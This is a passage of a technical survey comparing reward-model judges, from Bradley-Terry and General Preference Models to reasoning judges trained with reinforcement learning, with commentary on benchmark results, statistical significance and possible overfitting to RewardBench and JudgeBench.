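A direct classifier can represent cyclic preferences, but its verdict may change when the responses are swapped. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduces the General Preference Model, a judge that can represent cycles and is always antisymmetric. Like a Bradley-Terry judge, it reads each response separately, but it gives each one a vector instead of a single score. When each vector has two numbers, the model uses the formula from the earlier cyclic classifier example, $s(A,B) = a_1b_2-a_2b_1$. The sigmoid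 of $s$ is the probability that A is preferred.

If both vectors have length 1, $s$ is the sine of the angle from A's vector to B's. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each has a 70% chance of beating the next, because $s = \sin 120° = 0.87$.

For longer vectors, $s$ is a sum of such terms, one for each pair of numbers, with weights that depend on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which each response has the vector $(r, 1)$, which gives $s = r_A - r_B$.

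The paper compares the two judges after training on the same 80,000 or so pairs from the Skywork collection. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent, with the best vector length for each model size:

| Judge | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 2B | 67.3 | 63.4 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| General Preference Model, 2B | 79.6 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 88.6 | 82.3 |
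| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 88.6 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 96.5 | 90.6 |
| General Preference Model, 8B | 93.6 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 91.9 |

The gain with the 2-billion-parameter model is far larger than sampling error and holds across all 16 versions of the judge that the paper tests. These versions differ in vector length and scaling, and each beats Bradley-Terry by at least five points. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the best version leads by 1.3 points, and three of the 16 score lower than Bradley-Terry.

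Cycles are unlikely to explain the gain. A RewardBench item has one preferred and one rejected response, so there is usually no third response to complete a cycle. A judge with one score per response could in principle get every item right.

The extra numbers can help in other ways. Suppose the second number is positive for every response. The formula can then be rewritten as

$$s(A,B) = a_2b_2\left(\frac{a_1}{a_2}-\frac{b_1}{b_2}\right).$$

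The judge now ranks all responses by a single score, $a_1/a_2$, so its preferences are transitive. The product $a_2b_2$ controls how confident it is about each pair. If a response is hard to assess, the judge can shrink that response's vector, which moves every prediction about it towards 50% without changing its rank. A Bradley-Terry judge can't do this. Xing's model of attention has a similar factor, which differs between easy and hard pairs. Being able to adjust confidence separately from rank might make training less sensitive to noisy labels, though the experiments don't test this explanation.

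On datasets built to contain cycles, the General Preference Model reached 100% accuracy and the Bradley-Terry judge between 50% and 63%. No set of scores can get more than two thirds of the pairs in a three-way cycle right. But these cycles, as mentioned earlier, come from switching the rating criterion between comparisons. The paper's two examples of cycles under a single criterion use imagined evaluators with different tastes rather than actual votes.

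A further experiment used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the chatbots' answers with its own. In all 12 comparisons, the chatbot trained with the General Preference Model had a higher win rate than the one trained with Bradley-Terry. It also wrote longer answers, and in 10 of the 12 its win rate was lower after a correction for length. The paper suggests that the vectors capture the value of comprehensive answers, but a simpler possibility is that the judge over-rewards length.

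### Ratings as a second source of labels

Annotators can also rate each response on its own, for example from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. A judge can learn to predict these ratings by minimising the squared error. Wang and colleagues had both ratings and preferences for the same responses, so they could compare the two approaches fairly.

With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and the best Bradley-Terry judge, trained with the scaled loss, scored 92.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.5 points. When two judges answer the same questions, the error in the difference between them depends on how often they disagree. If exactly one of them is right on 5% of the pairs, it is about

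$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{2985}} = 0.0041,$$

or 0.4 points. The true figures are slightly higher because the overall score averages categories of different sizes. A gap of 0.3 points is therefore no evidence that either approach is better. The choice of Bradley-Terry loss made more difference, since the regular loss scored 91.5%.

Wang and colleagues also combined the approaches by training the judge on ratings and then on preferences with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which scored 93.7%. The 0.7-point gain over ratings alone suggests that combining them helps, but isn't conclusive. It makes sense that the two kinds of label would complement each other, because when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A final step, which exaggerates the change between the two training stages, raised the score to 94.1%. Wang and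 colleagues tried 28 strengths for this step, so the 0.4-point gain could easily be luck if they chose the strength by its RewardBench score.

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one language model jointly on pairwise preferences and on ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The model has two linear layers, one for the Bradley-Terry score and one for the ratings. The total loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus the squared error on the ratings, and the two parts can use different prompts and responses.

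These are RewardBench accuracies for the Bradley-Terry score, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and pairs from Unified-Feedback:

| Training | 40,000 pairs | 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry alone | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| Bradley-Terry with label smoothing | 61.1% | 70.6% |
| Bradley-Terry and ratings together | 71.0% | 72.8% |

The joint judge, trained on 40,000 pairs and about 20,000 human-rated responses, beat a plain Bradley-Terry judge trained on ten times as many pairs. More than half of its gain over a plain judge trained on 40,000 pairs came from Safety, which rose from 66.2% to 81.1%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the rating layer's accuracy also rose, from 66.0% when trained alone to 79.9% when trained jointly with 40,000 pairs.

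However, the joint judge learns from more data than either judge it is compared with, so the gain may come from the additional labels rather than from combining the losses. A fairer baseline would be a Bradley-Terry judge that also trains on the ratings, converted into preference pairs. Wang and colleagues tried such a conversion in early experiments and found that the resulting Bradley-Terry judges performed rather poorly.

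Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, joint training reduces the error of both layers. A second theorem guarantees that a response's average predicted rating is at least $c\,r-\varepsilon$, where $r$ is its Bradley-Terry score and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. Because they assume that the model's features are bounded, this is always true for a large enough $\varepsilon$, so the guarantee is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small. Their headline claim that a 7-billion-parameter judge outperforms a 70-billion one is based on scores of 89.0% and 88.8%, a difference of only 0.2 percentage points.

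The results on reward hacking are more convincing. Zhang and colleagues used each judge to pick the best of up to 405 responses, then scored the picks with a separate gold model. When Gemma judges were tested on prompts like those in training, the gold score fell with the plain Bradley-Terry judge as the number of responses grew, but kept rising with the joint judge.

The choice of training pairs can matter more than any of these changes to the judge. The plain Bradley-Terry judge in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* started from the same Gemma model and scored 74.9% after training on about 80,000 Skywork pairs, while the judge trained on 400,000 Unified-Feedback pairs scored 68.2%. The Skywork judge was much weaker on Chat (67% compared with 96%) but much stronger on Chat-Hard (63% compared with 38%).

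### How far a few hundred human labels go

Human labels need a lot of cleaning. Wang and colleagues raised the weighted kappa for agreement between their annotators from 0.49 to 0.88 by removing outlying annotations, samples with wide disagreement and near-ties.

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a Bradley-Terry judge can learn from small amounts of human data. In its political science data, crowdworkers had read pairs of texts and chosen the one in each pair that expressed more fear of immigration, attacked a political opponent more, or contained more grandstanding. These labels have the same form as preference labels and the training loss is the same, although the crowdworkers weren't asked which text they preferred.

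They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with under half a billion parameters, on different numbers of pairs. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, and the last row shows the best result for much larger language models that they only prompted:

| Training pairs | Immigration fear | Negative advertising | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74 | 78 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 80 | 65 |
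| 2,000 | 77 | 80 | 66 |
| All (2,729, 6,760 and 32,308) | 78 | 81 | 68 |
| Best prompted model | 77 | 81 | 69 |

Most of the accuracy came from the first 500 labeled pairs. On grandstanding, training on 65 times as many pairs raised accuracy by only four points. Accuracy understates the benefit of more data, though, because individual crowdworkers are inconsistent. Licht and colleagues also compared the judges' rankings with scores fitted to all the human comparisons. On grandstanding, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.67 with 500 training pairs to 0.78 with all the pairs, while the best prompted model reached 0.66.

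The accuracy figures somewhat overstate the fine-tuned judge's performance, because only one text in each test pair is guaranteed to be absent from training, and the other usually appeared there. Each text also appears in about 20 to 40 comparisons, whereas responses in a typical preference dataset appear in one. This might have made the labels more informative, although a preliminary test by Licht and colleagues found no consistent advantage for connected pairs.

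They also used the human comparisons to fit a Bradley-Terry score for each text, then trained DeBERTa to predict those scores by regression. This needed more data than training on the pairs directly. One possible reason is that the regression treats every fitted score as equally reliable, even if some rest on far fewer comparisons than others.

Licht and colleagues didn't fine-tune a direct classifier, but they did prompt models that hadn't been fine-tuned to judge texts both singly and in pairs. Each model rated texts one at a time and, separately, chose between two texts, with results averaged over both orders. With five examples in the prompt, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 was equally accurate with both methods on each of the three datasets. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was more accurate when rating one text at a time, by 1 point on immigration fear and 7 points on each of the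 other two datasets.

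## Experiments with judges that reason before deciding

Over a few rounds of training, the STaR-trained judges described earlier learned to write a rationale before their verdict. Many newer judges use reinforcement learning, which generates new rationales throughout training. These judges can score one response at a time or compare two. They are usually more accurate than plain Bradley-Terry judges trained on the same preference pairs, especially on mathematics and code.

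### How reinforcement learning trains a judge

Suppose a judge reads two responses, writes a rationale and ends with "A" or "B". For each preference pair, training samples several rationales from the judge. Each one earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm, then compares each reward $R_i$ with the others in its group:

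$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Training makes rationales with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If three of four verdicts are right, the rationale for each right verdict gets an advantage of 0.58, and the rationale for the wrong one gets $-1.73$. If the four verdicts are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

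Reinforcement learning trains the rationale as well as the verdict, which supervised fine-tuning on the label alone does not do. The preference data contains no rationales, but reinforcement learning doesn't need them because it uses the label only to check the verdict.

The two methods also treat disagreement between people differently. Suppose 69 in 100 people prefer A, and the judge answers "A" with probability $q$. Its average reward is

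$$0.69q + 0.31(1-q) = 0.31 + 0.38q,$$

which is highest when the judge always answers "A". The cross-entropy loss is lowest at $q = 0.69$. A reward for correct verdicts therefore encourages accuracy but not calibration.

### Results on HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* trained both plain Bradley-Terry judges and reasoning judges on about 40,000 human-labelled samples, which cover general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts. NVIDIA recruited specialists for the last three categories, such as people with software engineering experience for code.

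The Bradley-Terry judges started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The reasoning judges write a critique and then a score, and can "vote" by averaging the scores from 32 attempts. In each cell of the table, the first figure is accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors, and the second is accuracy on JudgeBench, which has 350 hard pairs with objectively correct answers:

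| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Reasoning | Reasoning, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 78.5 / 68.9 | 82.7 / 75.1 | 84.0 / 78.6 |
| English only | 79.9 / 73.7 | 82.8 / 73.4 | 84.1 / 77.1 |
| Multilingual only | 82.4 / 69.4 | 84.2 / 72.3 | 85.5 / 76.3 |

The best Bradley-Terry results, 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, come from two different judges. Without voting, the reasoning judges did better in five of the six comparisons. A JudgeBench score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the 6.2-point gap is the only one on that benchmark that is much larger than sampling error.

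The reasoning judges started from a different model than the other judges, so some of their improvement may come from the starting model. The team first tried the Llama model with 70 billion parameters that the other judges used, without success, and then switched to a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model already trained to reason.

The reasoning judges also use more computation. A Bradley-Terry judge does about as much computation as a language model needs to generate one token, while a rationale may take hundreds of tokens. The team estimates that one reasoned evaluation takes over 100 times as much computation as a Bradley-Terry evaluation, so 32 votes take over 3,200 times as much.

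### A Bradley-Terry likelihood over sampled rationales

Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, train a reasoning judge with the Bradley-Terry likelihood instead of a reward for correct verdicts. Their judge reads one response $y$, writes a rationale $o$, and then answers whether the response is good. The strength of the response is the probability of "Yes", averaged over all the rationales the judge might write:

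$$p(y) = \text{average over } o \text{ of } P(\text{Yes} \mid y, o).$$

The probability that A is preferred is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$, as in Bradley's taste test.

A plain Bradley-Terry judge computes its scores exactly, but this judge can only estimate $p$ from a sample of rationales. Suppose it writes two rationales for each response, and the probabilities of "Yes" are 0.9 and 0.3 for the preferred response and 0.4 both times for the rejected one. Averaging these gives strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, so the loss is $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$. Computing the loss separately for each combination of rationales and then averaging would incorrectly give 0.61.

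Standard reinforcement learning maximises an average reward, whereas this log-likelihood is the logarithm of a ratio of averages. A common workaround is to bound $\log p_A$ from below, using the fact that the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average. But the log-likelihood also contains $-\log(p_A+p_B)$, for which the same inequality gives an upper bound instead of a lower one.

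Feng and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, directly. If A is the preferred response, it is

$$\nabla\text{loss} = -\frac{p_B}{p_A+p_B}\,\bigl(\nabla\log p_A - \nabla\log p_B\bigr).$$

The fraction is the probability that the judge gives to the wrong outcome, which is also the size of the push in ordinary Bradley-Terry training. In the example it is 0.4. The remaining terms are estimated from the sampled rationales:

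$$\nabla\log p \approx \sum_i \omega_i\bigl(\nabla\log P(\text{Yes}\mid y,o_i) + \nabla\log P(o_i\mid y)\bigr), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid y,o_i)}{\sum_j P(\text{Yes}\mid y,o_j)}.$$

Inside the brackets, the first term trains the answer and the second trains the rationale. For the preferred response in the example, the weights $\omega$ are 0.75 and 0.25, so the rationale that led to a confident "Yes" counts three times as much as the other. In practice, the weights serve as GRPO rewards for the rationales. The method samples four rationales per response, and the estimate becomes exact as that number grows.

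They tested the method on three datasets, each with 14,000 to 20,000 training pairs. The table averages pairwise accuracy over four starting models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

| Judge | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 67.9 | 59.5 | 79.6 |
| Direct classifier (GRAM), no rationale | 68.0 | 51.0 | 75.2 |
| GRPO, comparing two responses | 63.6 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
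| GRPO, scoring one response | 57.2 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization | 70.4 | 61.4 | 84.7 |

The new method beat plain Bradley-Terry in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Each dataset had at most 1,000 test pairs, so many of the individual gaps could be due to chance, but their consistency is convincing. The gains were largest in mathematics, ranging from 3.1 to 9.1 points.

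When Feng and colleagues gave a plain Bradley-Terry judge rationales written by the untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama, the judge's accuracy on mathematics rose by only 0.9 points, compared with 4.4 points for the new method. Removing the new method's weighting by the probability of the wrong outcome lowered accuracy on mathematics from 81.6% to 62.1%.

They attribute the near-chance results of the GRPO judges to a reward that doesn't take the Bradley-Terry model into account. The training set-up may also have contributed, since the models were small and hadn't first been fine-tuned on examples of the required format. RM-R1, a released judge that had such fine-tuning, also did poorly, scoring 55.0% on mathematics. The failure isn't general, though, since GRPO works well in other experiments that start from stronger models.

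### Comparing groups of evaluations

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, ICML 2026) also trains a judge that evaluates one response at a time. The judge writes a critique and then a score from 0 to 10. Preference pairs contain no correct scores, so the training signal comes from comparing evaluations of the two responses.

For each pair, the judge writes four evaluations of the preferred response and four of the rejected one. An evaluation of the preferred response gets $+1$ if its score is above the rejected response's average score, and $-1$ otherwise. An evaluation of the rejected response gets $+1$ if its score is below the preferred response's average. If annotators called the preferred response "much better", the gap between the score and the average must be at least one point.

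Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 7, 8, 6 and 4, and the rejected one gets 5, 7, 3 and 4. The averages are 6.25 and 4.75. The preferred response's 4 and the rejected response's 7 each get a reward of $-1$, and every other evaluation gets $+1$. GRPO then makes the two misleading critiques less likely.

The researchers derived the method from the Bradley-Terry model, but the version they use doesn't keep the model's likelihood. A version closer to Bradley-Terry rewarded each evaluation with the average of $\sigma(s_{\text{preferred}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$ over the scores in the other group, and training collapsed. This reward keeps rising as the scores move apart, even when they are already in the right order. Song and colleagues think GRPO's rescaling within each group amplified the effect and drove scores to the extremes.

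Their main comparison is better matched than the one in HelpSteer3-Preference. All the judges started from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, and the trained ones used the same 21,000 pairs, drawn from HelpSteer3-Preference after removing weak preferences and long inputs:

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Untrained Qwen3, reasoning and scoring one response | 76.8 | 68.9 | 72.9 |
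| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Reasoning and comparing two responses | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

Both trained reasoning judges beat the plain Bradley-Terry judge by more than five points on average. They performed about equally well overall, so reasoning mattered more here than whether the judge scored responses separately or compared them. The untrained model did at least as well as the Bradley-Terry judge, so much of the advantage of reasoning seems to come from abilities the language model had before it saw any preference pairs.

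The written critique accounts for some of the gain. When Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to output only a score, its average fell from 74.0% to 71.6%. But IRPM took 82 hours to train on eight GPUs, while the plain Bradley-Terry judge took 21.

Averaging two scores per response raised IRPM's accuracy across four benchmarks from 77.2% to 79.6%, and averaging eight raised it to 81.4%. Part of the gain comes from breaking ties, which counted as half right. A single evaluation gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of pairs, and averaging two cut this to 2.3%. If the judge was as accurate on the newly separated pairs as on the rest, breaking ties accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.4 points gained by averaging two scores.

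### Reasoning only when a quick verdict is uncertain

Many pairs are easy enough to judge without a rationale. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge that first outputs a one-letter verdict and writes a rationale only if its confidence is low. Confidence is measured by the absolute value of the log-odds between the two letters, and the first verdict stands if this is at least 5. Otherwise, the judge reconsiders both responses in writing and gives a final verdict.

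Zhu and colleagues built the judge by fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on labels, then training it using GRPO with a reward for the final verdict. During GRPO, they presented each pair twice, once with "A" filled in as the quick verdict and once with "B". One of the two is always wrong, so the judge can't get the full reward by repeating the quick verdict.

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
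|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, quick verdict only | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy, reasoning when unsure | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% |
| Accuracy, always reasoning | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% |
| Share of pairs sent to reasoning | 33% | 41% | 66% |
| Errors among confident quick verdicts | 3.0% | 12.5% | 22.9% |

Reasoning only when the judge was unsure kept about 70% of the average gain from always reasoning. However, the judge is badly calibrated. A log-odds of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, so a calibrated judge would be wrong on fewer than 1% of its verdicts above that threshold. The confidence measure is still useful because errors were much more common below the threshold, at 19% to 43%.

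Zhu and colleagues also separated the effects of training and reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning alone, adding a rationale raised average accuracy only from 76.0% to 76.4%. After GRPO without the filled-in verdicts, adding a rationale raised accuracy from 79.2% to 82.7%. The judge seems to need reinforcement learning to make good use of a rationale. The full method, which includes the filled-in verdicts, scored only 0.2 points higher (82.9%) when it always reasoned, although Zhu and colleagues call those verdicts crucial.

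The best earlier judge in the CAMEL paper's comparison averaged 79.7%. It was a 70-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry judge trained on different data. CAMEL's lead over it comes mostly from RM-Bench. The comparison omits the English Bradley-Terry judge from HelpSteer3-Preference, which scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, above CAMEL's best result there.

### How much data a reasoning judge needs

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Think-J*, a paper from the AAAI conference, compare a reasoning judge with Bradley-Terry classifiers and supervised fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned the judge on 707 preference pairs with rationales written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. They then used reinforcement learning on either HH-RLHF or HelpSteer2-Preference. These are the RewardBench scores in percent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5:

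| Training | Llama, HH-RLHF | Llama, HelpSteer2 | Qwen, HH-RLHF | Qwen, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 68.8 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| 707 examples with rationales | 76.5 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on labels | 72.2 | 54.6 | 77.0 | 83.5 |
| Bradley-Terry | 79.7 | 83.9 | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| Think-J | 81.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 85.3 |

Think-J scored highest in all four settings, but its lead over Bradley-Terry ranged from 0.2 to 8.0 points. Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of reinforcement learning and reported the better one, which gives Think-J a slight advantage. Among the judges that don't reason, Bradley-Terry beat supervised fine-tuning in three of the four settings. The 54.6% for supervised fine-tuning is far below the untrained model's score, so that run probably went wrong.

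Training on the 707 examples alone improved Llama by 7.7 points and Qwen by 2.6. The team chose these examples from 10,000 labelled pairs, and the judge also learned from a stronger model's rationales, so the figure of 707 overstates how sample-efficient the method is.

A 32-billion-parameter version trained on about 9,800 samples scored 90.5% on RewardBench. The other fine-tuned judges in the comparison used between 5,000 and 2 million samples and scored 66.6% to 90.0%. The judges started from different models, so these results don't show that reasoning reduces the need for labels. Without judge training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 86.5%, higher than most of the other judges.

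The experiment on label quality is more informative. Huang and colleagues used an existing reward model to divide HH-RLHF into four groups by quality and trained judges on each. On the two cleaner groups, the Bradley-Terry classifier matched or beat Think-J. On the two noisier groups, its accuracy dropped sharply, even below chance, while Think-J's stayed fairly stable, possibly because a classifier can learn to reverse its preferences when many labels are wrong, whereas a reasoning judge would also have to write rationales that support the wrong answers.

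### Where reasoning helps

Reasoning is most useful when a judge can work out which response is correct. The judges that HelpSteer3-Preference reports for its full training set show this clearly. Their RM-Bench accuracy by category, without voting, was:

| Judge | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73.6% | 82.7% | 66.1% | 91.4% |
| Reasoning | 73.7% | 91.4% | 75.0% | 90.6% |

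The reasoning judge gained almost nine points in mathematics and code but almost nothing in chat, and did slightly worse on safety. The different starting models could explain some of this. But Feng and colleagues used the same starting models throughout and found a similar pattern, with average gains over plain Bradley-Terry of 5.1 points in mathematics and about 2 points on their other two datasets.

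*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that without reasoning, Bradley-Terry judges tend to learn surface features that correlate with the labels. For example, a Bradley-Terry judge trained only on HelpSteer3-Preference's coding samples scored just 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding problems. HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators had considered comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench counts only correctness.

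Huang and colleagues' results on RewardBench's Reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code, fit the pattern less well. After training on HelpSteer2-Preference, the Bradley-Terry classifier beat Think-J by 14.0 points with Llama but lost by 19.0 with Qwen. Formatting may explain these large differences. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solutions put the final answer in a box and the incorrect ones put it under a heading, so a judge that favors boxed answers can score well without checking the mathematics.

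## Results on public benchmarks and prediction contests

Most public benchmarks test whether a judge recognises a correct answer, which is only part of predicting what people prefer. Two contests that used votes from Chatbot Arena came closer to testing that. Bradley-Terry judges hold many of the best benchmark scores, and a direct classifier won the 2024 contest. However, the judges came from different teams and differ in too many other ways, including how they were trained, for either result to show which design is better.

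### What each benchmark tests

| Benchmark | Task | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Choose between two responses | Mostly checkable faults, such as a bug or a wrong fact |
| RM-Bench | Choose between two responses whose style varies | Correctness of the content |
| JudgeBench | Choose between two answers to a hard problem | Known correct answers |
| RMB | Choose between two responses, or find the best of several | Scores from GPT-4 |
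| RewardBench 2 | Find the one good response among four | A different check for each subset |
| PPE Preference | Choose between two chatbots' answers | Human votes on Chatbot Arena |

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) separates benchmarks that measure correctness from those that measure agreement with someone's preference. Only RMB and PPE Preference (part of Preference Proxy Evaluations) measure agreement with preference, and only PPE Preference uses human votes. The distinction isn't sharp, because people care about correctness too. Under the *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines, for instance, annotators should prefer an answer that gets the date and location wrong to one that names the wrong winning team, if the user mainly wanted to know who won.

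RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the length and formatting of the responses. In its hard condition, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter judge that scores each response separately, gets 92.1% right in the easy condition and 54.0% in the hard one. An earlier 27-billion-parameter judge from the company Skywork gets only 42.1% right in the hard condition, so it scores the more elaborate but incorrect response higher more often than not.

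For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 14 language models to about 3,200 prompts from real users. GPT-4 listed five features that a good answer to each prompt should have, then scored every answer on a five-point scale. The team paired answers with different scores, producing over 18,000 pairs. When three people compared a random sample, they agreed with GPT-4 on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs. A judge that scores much higher than these rates on RMB is predicting GPT-4's choices better than it predicts people's.

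RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users:

| Subset | Prompts | How the makers identified the good response |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on whether it was accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check |
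| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written rubrics, then people checked |
| Focus | 495 | The bad responses answered a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | The makers wrote and checked the answers with help from AI models |

Outside its ties subset, RewardBench 2 requires a judge to rank one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. If a judge ranks the good response above each bad one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it passes $0.9^3 = 73\%$ of the items. Judges score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly because of this format.

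The ties subset contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. Suppose a judge scores the right answers between 2.6 and 3.0 and the best wrong answer 2.4. The order is correct, but the gap of 0.2 is smaller than the spread of 0.4, so the judge loses credit. This test suits judges that score one response at a time.

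### Why RewardBench stopped separating the best judges

By mid-2025 the top open judges scored above 95% on RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) compared 31 leading open judges and found that improving from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not reliably raise scores on newer benchmarks. INF-ORM, for example, scored higher than a prompted GPT-4o on RewardBench (95.1% against 86.7%) but lower on the human votes of PPE Preference (64.2% against 67.7%).

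Part of the problem is formatting, such as the boxed answers in RewardBench's mathematics problems, and part is the labels. In a check by Zhou and colleagues, people agreed with 89% of a sample of RewardBench's harmlessness labels but only 72% of a sample of its Chat-Hard labels. A judge that scores 90% on Chat-Hard therefore agrees with the benchmark's labels more often than those people did.

Training data can also overlap with the test data. After a judge trained on Skywork's first collection of 80,000 pairs topped RewardBench, Lambert found that the collection overlapped with the benchmark, according to Zhilin Wang (2025) in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. Skywork then removed the examples that shared long runs of words with RewardBench.

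RewardBench still seems informative about judges that nobody has tuned to it. Malik and colleagues compared scores for 17 of the Bradley-Terry judges they had trained, and RewardBench had a correlation of 0.97 with RewardBench 2 and 0.94 with PPE Preference. The two versions of RewardBench agreed less well on other teams' judges, and Malik and colleagues suggest that developers may have optimised for the first version. But Malik and colleagues had picked their 17 judges to vary in quality, which alone raises a correlation.

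### Where each kind of judge stands

Liu and colleagues released the Skywork-Reward-V2 judges in July 2025. They used the plain Bradley-Terry loss and spent their effort on the data, 26 million pairs selected from public sources. People labelled a small part carefully. Language models labelled more, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and trained judges then filtered the rest. An experimental version added the discarded pairs with their labels reversed, for 40 million in total. The accuracies are in percent:

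| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 64.2 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| J1, 70B, reasons first | 93.3 | 66.3 | – | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7 | 67.7 | 73.8 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 96.4 | 77.3 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Same, 40 million pairs | 97.8 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 96.0 | 83.4 |

The JudgeBench column may put J1 at an unfair disadvantage. J1's 8-billion-parameter version scores 42.0%, below random guessing, probably because the scoring counts a verdict as wrong if it changes when the answers are swapped.

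Zhilin Wang, first author of *HelpSteer2-Preference*, considers the Skywork results implausibly high, especially on JudgeBench, where a judge that writes no reasoning almost matched o3-mini, a reasoning model. JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions include an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang tested for overfitting by deleting this instruction and the repeated letters, which shouldn't affect which answer is correct. The 40-million-pair judge's score fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while the scores of four other Skywork judges fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points.

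That is a good reason for suspicion, but not proof. The 40-million-pair judge lost 21 pairs net, and the related 26-million-pair judge lost 7. If five verdicts in each test also changed from wrong to right, the difference of 14 pairs is only about twice its standard error. Wang doesn't call the case definite either. Skywork hadn't released the training data, so outsiders couldn't check it for overlap.

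RewardBench 2 appeared shortly before these judges, and its prompts were mostly new. These are the maintainers' own figures in percent, for a selection of high-scoring judges:

| Judge | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Bradley-Terry) | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, 72B (fine-tuned to apply written criteria) | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
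| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (prompted) | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Malik and colleagues' best, 70B (Bradley-Terry) | 76.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 86.5 | 88.3 |

Gemini's lead in mathematics fits the earlier finding that reasoning helps most when a judge can work out the answer. The maintainers also tested prompted models in two ways, having them rate each response separately or choose among all four, and reported the better result for each model.

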